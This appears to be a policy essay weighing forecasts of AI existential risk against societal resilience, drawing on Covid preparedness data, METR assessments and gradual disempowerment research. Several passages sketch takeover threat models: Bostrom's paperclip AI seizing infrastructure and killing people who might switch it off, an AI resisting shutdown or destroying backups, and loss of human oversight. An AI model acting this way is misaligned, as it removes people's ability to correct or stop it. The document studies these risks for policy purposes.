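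The UN's disaster-risk office has also taken up the subject. Its 2023 report *Hazards with Escalation Potential* examines which hazards that governments already track could become global or existential catastrophes. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, wrote another report for the office that year, *Existential Risk and Rapid Technological Change*, which applies the office's approach to new technologies. The institute is longtermist and the office mostly deals with floods and earthquakes, so people from the two traditions can evidently work together.

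Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has combined the study of specific hazards with the study of resilience for over a decade. Baum and his colleague Anthony Barrett modelled the hazard from superintelligent AI with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to combinations of smaller ones. Baum has also studied how survivors of a catastrophe might feed themselves and rebuild. *Double Catastrophe* (2013), which he wrote with Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra, examined the interrupted cooling scheme that Cremer and Kemp later used as their example. Baum and Barrett have proposed an integrated assessment that would evaluate each possible measure by its effect on all the risks together, because a measure that lowers one risk can raise another.

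The appeal of general measures is easy to see if one extends Baum's split between an initial event and its severity to many hazards:

total risk = sum over hazards of P(hazard) × P(catastrophe if it happens).

Total existential risk is approximately the sum of the risks from each hazard when those risks are small. If grain stores and repair plans cut the chance of catastrophe from every hazard by a tenth, they cut the total by a tenth, regardless of which hazard is most likely. But grain stores might do nothing against an AI system that is actively trying to stay in control. In that case, they would reduce the total by only 4 per cent on Ord's figures, which attribute 60 per cent of all existential risk to unaligned AI. If AI accounted for 1 per cent, they would reduce it by 9.9 per cent. Choosing between grain stores and AI safety research therefore requires a rough estimate of the risk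 from AI.

### Resilience to AI

For AI, resilience mostly means adapting society to systems that somebody will build anyway. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling developers gets harder as costs fall. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Controls on developers act on the first two stages, while adaptation helps society avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage afterwards.

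One of their examples is a gradual loss of control in which nobody intends harm. Companies, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. The AI's work becomes too complicated for people to check, so they rely on AI auditors as well. The initial harm comes when AI is making high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. If the systems' goals conflict with people's, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

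To avoid this, regulators could keep AI out of certain decisions until developers prove it trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. As a defence, the law could require human approval, as a 2023 US Senate bill would have done for launching nuclear weapons. Organisations could also audit AI decisions before acting on them and protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from their posts, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that hurt consumers. Shared incident reports could help institutions spot a pattern of failures.

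The remedy looks like the weakest of the three because it needs an agency that can still recognise a bad decision-maker and enforce its removal, but by this stage people have lost effective oversight. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations and make no claims about their merits. They acknowledge that some damage may become irreversible before society adapts.

Their definition of resilience also includes forecasting. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, and the first step is to "identify, forecast, and assess risks". The defences they list include heavy investment in making AI act as people wish even where nobody can supervise it, a problem that many people who forecast AI takeover already work on.

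Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim for resilience, that it should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They borrow a definition of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and sort the measures into four groups:

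- protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for instance through technical expertise in government and research on risks
- early-warning systems, defences against known dangers, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers
- encouraging competition, open models and a variety of regulators

They call everything except the last group "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that open models and competition might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend pursuing both cautiously and changing course if AI develops differently than they expect. So part of their programme depends on how likely superintelligence is, even though they reject numerical estimates of AI risk. A government that followed their advice would have to decide what evidence should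 make it stop, and stopping would not recall model weights that developers had already released.

By late 2026 they had moved closer to this problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central", with alignment as one part of a broad portfolio. But the first question on the agenda of their new research organisation, STABL, is how to measure progress towards self-improving AI, with the aim of providing early warning. This is research on a hazard, and much of it would be equally useful to people who expect an AI takeover.

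The proposals for infrastructure are more concrete and depend much less on views about superintelligence. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards added now, before operators build AI so deeply into their systems that changing course becomes too expensive. In August 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the US government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure, arguing that one attack could cascade through many industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November, makes 18 recommendations for protecting the computers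 that run physical equipment. The coalition has an interest in the spending it recommends, but that doesn't reduce the risk to equipment such as the controllers in a water plant.

Whether resilience is still neglected depends partly on one large pledge. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the AI company OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. The foundation's site describes this sum as an initial commitment "across two programs", AI resilience and curing diseases, and gives no split. Grants so far are much smaller. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million for resilience, about 0.5% of the pledge. The disease programme announced $100 million in April 2026, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen,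 2026) announced more than $125 million in additional funding in September.

The foundation also uses "resilience" broadly. Its resilience programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models, which includes alignment research. The money could pay for air filters in schools or for a study of whether models deceive their developers. Until the foundation publishes a breakdown, we can't use the $25 billion figure to estimate spending on society's ability to withstand a shock.

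### What Covid-19 did to a preparedness score

Forecasters can publish a number and check it against what happens, but measures of resilience have had one comparable test on a large scale. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The scores covered prevention, early detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, against an average of 40.2. New Zealand came 35th and Vietnam 50th.

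Covid-19 appeared within months. By June 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom were among the worst-hit countries, while New Zealand and Vietnam were doing far better than their ranks suggested. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) adds that Jamaica and Fiji, which had ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the virus. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between countries' index scores and their deaths per million, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reported that most published attempts to check the index found it had failed its first real test.

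Those early comparisons were unfair to the index in several ways, including their timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between score and death rate was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. That is a respectable correlation, though it leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70). It is also hard to put much faith in the index as a predictor when the result depends so heavily on the date chosen.

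Another problem was that poorly prepared countries tended to record a smaller share of their Covid deaths. Suppose Covid kills 100 people per 100,000 in a well-prepared country that records 90 per cent of these deaths, and 150 per 100,000 in a poorly prepared one that records 30 per cent. The official rates are 90 and 45, so the better-prepared country appears to have had twice the death rate. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, and Covid was much deadlier for the old. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2024) corrected for under-recording and age, while holding national income constant. The table shows how death rates 300 days after a country's first reported case differed for each 10 per cent increase in its score.

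| Death rate used | Difference in deaths | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Corrected for under-reporting | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | −10% | −19.5% to 0 |

The corrections change the score from an apparent slight harm to a modest benefit, though its range just reaches zero. At 100 days, the fully corrected difference was larger, about 16 per cent, and clearly distinguishable from zero.

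Other work with corrected data is less encouraging. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, examined 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for differences such as age. Infection rates were lower in countries where people had more trust in the government and in each other. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths from all causes with the pre-pandemic trend in 59 countries instead of using official Covid counts. Higher scores on the preparedness index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. They conclude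 that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

This may be slightly harsh, because a useful but moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. If 59 countries split evenly, each group has about thirty, and a correlation among thirty countries has to reach about 0.36 to count as significant. But Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, published after the pandemic began, so their positive results are not a clean test of prediction either. Only early detection and the risk environment were significantly associated with deaths in 2021, and rich countries had their largest lead over emerging ones in the risk environment. The index seems partly to measure the advantage of being a rich, well-run country.

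By the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor apply to AI forecasts, general preparedness does a little better than extinction probabilities, because it has been put to a relevant test, which found some signal. But Covid was only one kind of hazard, and a fairly mild one by the standards of this field. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than fifty times as many. Inferring a country's chances in such a catastrophe from its Covid record is much like inferring the risk of extinction by 2100 from a forecaster's record on next year's AI benchmarks. Comparing countries also cannot show how resilient the whole world is, because there is only one world to observe and outside help disappears when every country is in trouble.

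Resilience to a specific failure is much easier to measure than general resilience. The 200 hospitals could disconnect their AI supplier for a day, count the delays and errors, fix what went wrong and repeat the test the next year. A grid operator can rehearse restarting the network without its usual software. If performance improves between drills, the hospital or grid has become more resilient to that failure, whatever its score on a general index. A month without the supplier, or a model that resists being switched off, would be much harder to rehearse.

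## Which approach suits which AI catastrophe, and what should be done?

Backups and drills are useful only if people are still in charge after a failure, and that depends on how the catastrophe comes about. Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes computers, factories and power stations to make more paperclips, and eliminates people because they might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

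Kasirzadeh sets an accumulative scenario in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, forged videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe, and homes are full of devices criminals can hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI system in the story is powerful enough to take over the world, and a society without the earlier damage might have survived the same blackout.

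One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid is evidence that shocks travel fast, not that societies cannot recover from them. Kasirzadeh describes the collapse in detail but gives little reason why survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries. The scenario is therefore a better argument for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and Kasirzadeh allows for that weaker reading.

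### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that need not involve a crash. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because someone else pays for the customer's own work.

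Suppose AI does nearly every job better and more cheaply than people. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People stop training for work they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace. As less money goes to workers, their preferences have less effect on what companies produce, and strikes and boycotts lose their force. Companies use some of their growing wealth to influence policy, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

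In the milder version, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but no longer have much say in where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. Neither version requires an AI system to plot against anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop this process because losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the slide, such as organised resistance.

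This is a little unfair, because both papers include resistance. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, which provokes governments into more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that resist automation to be displaced by those that adopt it. Both expect resistance to fail, but neither shows that it must. Jedlička also points out that people react to what they expect. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may revolt before it does. A revolt might stop the slide towards catastrophe, or start a conflict that is itself dangerous.

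### Recovering from a shock and resisting a takeover

Resilience suits Kasirzadeh's accumulative route almost by definition, since the collapse happens when resilience runs out. Governments can work to restore it without knowing whether the trigger will be a cyberattack, a market crash or a war. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control. No single agent or event causes it, so much of the work has to happen in society, by managing how AI spreads and making sure people's needs are met.

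Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. Suppose the AI in the 200 hospitals never fails, and after ten years it runs them with no doctors and hardly any managers. Every drill would go well, yet nobody could change how the hospitals treat patients. To detect this, researchers would have to track who can still overrule the system as well as whether the service keeps running. Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to estimate disempowerment and protect human influence, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

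Recovery from an AI takeover may be impossible. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, because nobody gets to learn from the first failure. Unlike an earthquake, an AI system in control could also deliberately destroy grain stores and disable backup suppliers.

But resilience also includes withstanding a shock, which might still help. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, a takeover spreads quickly because so much infrastructure is connected to the AI and cannot correct the AI's actions. If power stations can run offline and no AI can launch nuclear weapons, a hostile AI has less to seize. These barriers might not stop an AI much smarter than the people who built them, but they should work better against weaker systems, which developers will presumably build first.

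For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, regulators in each sector would watch for harms and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks.

### How much time is there?

Repairing a society's weaknesses takes years, and AI may advance too quickly for that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for the assessment. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent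 of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

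To see why the range matters, suppose that power companies need four years to install manual backups, and that a dangerous capability would have been six years away at the old pace. If progress is twice as fast, the capability arrives in three years, a year before the backups are ready. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, it arrives in about 4.3 years, shortly after the backups are installed.

Speed is a problem for targeted work too, since alignment research and treaties also take years. Hospitals do not buy new systems twice as fast just because the models improve twice as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow is fairly reassuring about accumulative harms, which require widespread use, but less so about a takeover that might begin on a developer's own computers before anyone else has adopted the system.

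### When does a targeted measure win?

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice. Two measures cost the same, and every scenario would do equal harm if it happened. A targeted measure removes 80 per cent of the expected harm from one scenario, say an AI takeover, and does nothing about the rest. A general measure removes 20 per cent of the harm in all of them. Call the total risk R and the takeover's share of it s. The reductions are

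targeted: 0.8 × s × R
general: 0.2 × R.

The targeted measure removes more risk than the general one when s is above 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. If the general measure does nothing against a takeover, it removes only 0.2 × (1 − s) × R, and the threshold falls to 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2), or 20 per cent.

| Takeover's share of the risk | Targeted measure removes | General measure removes | General measure, if useless against takeover |
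|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| 20% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 60% | 48% | 20% | 8% |

R cancels from the comparison, so someone who considers extinction probabilities worthless can still make it. But they have to judge the size of s, which does not cancel. Anyone who picks the general measure on these terms is implicitly judging that a takeover makes up less than a quarter of the risk, or less than a fifth.

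The choice also depends on how well the measures work, which may be as hard to estimate as takeover's share of the total risk. The last row uses the share implied by Ord's figures, and the targeted measure is clearly better there. If it removed only 30 per cent of the takeover risk instead of 80, takeover would have to make up 67 per cent of the total risk for the targeted measure to be the better choice, or 40 per cent if the general measure did nothing against takeover. Ord's share lies between those two thresholds, so someone who accepted his figures would have to decide whether general resilience does anything against a hostile AI.

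### Warning signs

Other methods try to help people prepare without giving a probability of extinction. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to choose early warning signs. Experts start with an event that worries them, such as the arrival of AI that can do every job. They list the milestones on the way to it and draw arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. The milestones that many others depend on are the "canaries", named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

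Cremer and Whittlestone's example used more than thirty abilities that experts had said deep learning lacked. One candidate canary was flexible memory, the ability to store information so that a system can retrieve and update it. Flexible memory requires compact representations of the world, because raw experience takes up too much space. A system needs flexible memory to reinterpret old data, to keep learning as new data arrives, and to carry out plans whose rewards come much later. Progress on memory should therefore be an early sign of progress on all of these abilities.

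Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the warnings to prompt public debate while there was still time to influence the technology. They said the method needed testing in practice, assumed a delay between the warning and the event, and did not help researchers choose which event to worry about. The last limitation is a large one, because researchers must still judge which events are likely and serious enough to watch for.

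Anthropic's safety policy offers a rough test of warning signs in general, though not of this method. The company had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If a company and an outside reviewer with access to its private data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, the public has little chance of knowing. These capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

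### Role-play

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that began at CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lets people rehearse decisions about AI. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Typically two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides what AI research to fund. Teams don't learn each other's choices until the facilitator works out the results, and they can keep some moves secret even then. Research moves teams through levels of increasingly powerful AI, while the facilitator tracks their budgets and their military, diplomatic and cyber strength.

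*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams repeatedly made international agreements that then came under strain. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. In most games, companies developed AI faster than governments could deal with the consequences, and governments usually adopted policies in response to something that had already gone wrong.

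That last pattern is weak evidence about the world, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The lessons came from the recollections of three facilitators who had also helped create the game and had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worked on AI or were training to. This probably made their moves more realistic but also made the players more likely to share the designers' assumptions.

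There is little evidence that either method improves decisions. Cremer and Whittlestone offered theirs as a prototype. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that evaluations of the game's effect on players were forthcoming, but even a good result would not show that players who learned something later governed better. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) cites a track record for role-play in business, medicine and politics, so role-play is worth trying for AI. A stronger test would randomly assign officials to play the game or read a briefing, then have independent judges compare how the two groups handled a new crisis.

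### One government that uses both

The British government already combines the two approaches. The 2025 edition of its National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for dozens of emergencies, from floods to cyberattacks, and scores each for likelihood and impact. Its Chronic Risks Analysis, published the same year, covers slower pressures that gradually weaken a country, including some from AI. This division between emergencies and slower pressures resembles Kasirzadeh's, although neither document estimates the chance of human extinction.

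The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has advised the government to do more to both predict AI catastrophes and build resilience. Its 2021 report *Future Proof* recommended a government chief risk officer and better tracking of progress in AI. In 2024 the Centre called for a system for reporting AI incidents. Ord, who has estimated the probability of extinction, co-wrote *Future Proof*, so the same researcher can work on both prediction and resilience.

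A risk register does not guarantee readiness. Pandemic flu had been at or near the top of Britain's register for years when Covid arrived, but the public inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had identified roughly the right kind of hazard but planned too narrowly for one version of it.

### Should anyone slow AI down?

People who distrust forecasts still disagree about whether to slow AI. Cremer and Kemp would consider moratoria, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development, partly because they think keeping powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile.

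Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Cremer and Kemp about what to do when nobody has a reliable probability. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, while Cremer and Kemp call for public deliberation, in effect asking developers to justify going ahead. Better forecasts might narrow this disagreement but could not end it, because it is partly about who may impose a risk on whom.

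The rest of the dispute is about facts, such as whether rival countries would keep to a moratorium and whether AI is more dangerous when a few companies control it or when anyone can download it. Enforcing a ban might require the surveillance and emergency powers that Cremer and Kemp fear, while leaving development alone might allow the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

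A government could also agree in advance, without estimating the probability of extinction, to pause AI work when a particular warning sign appears. It would need to choose the sign, give someone outside the companies enough access to check it, and decide what would have to be true before work resumed.
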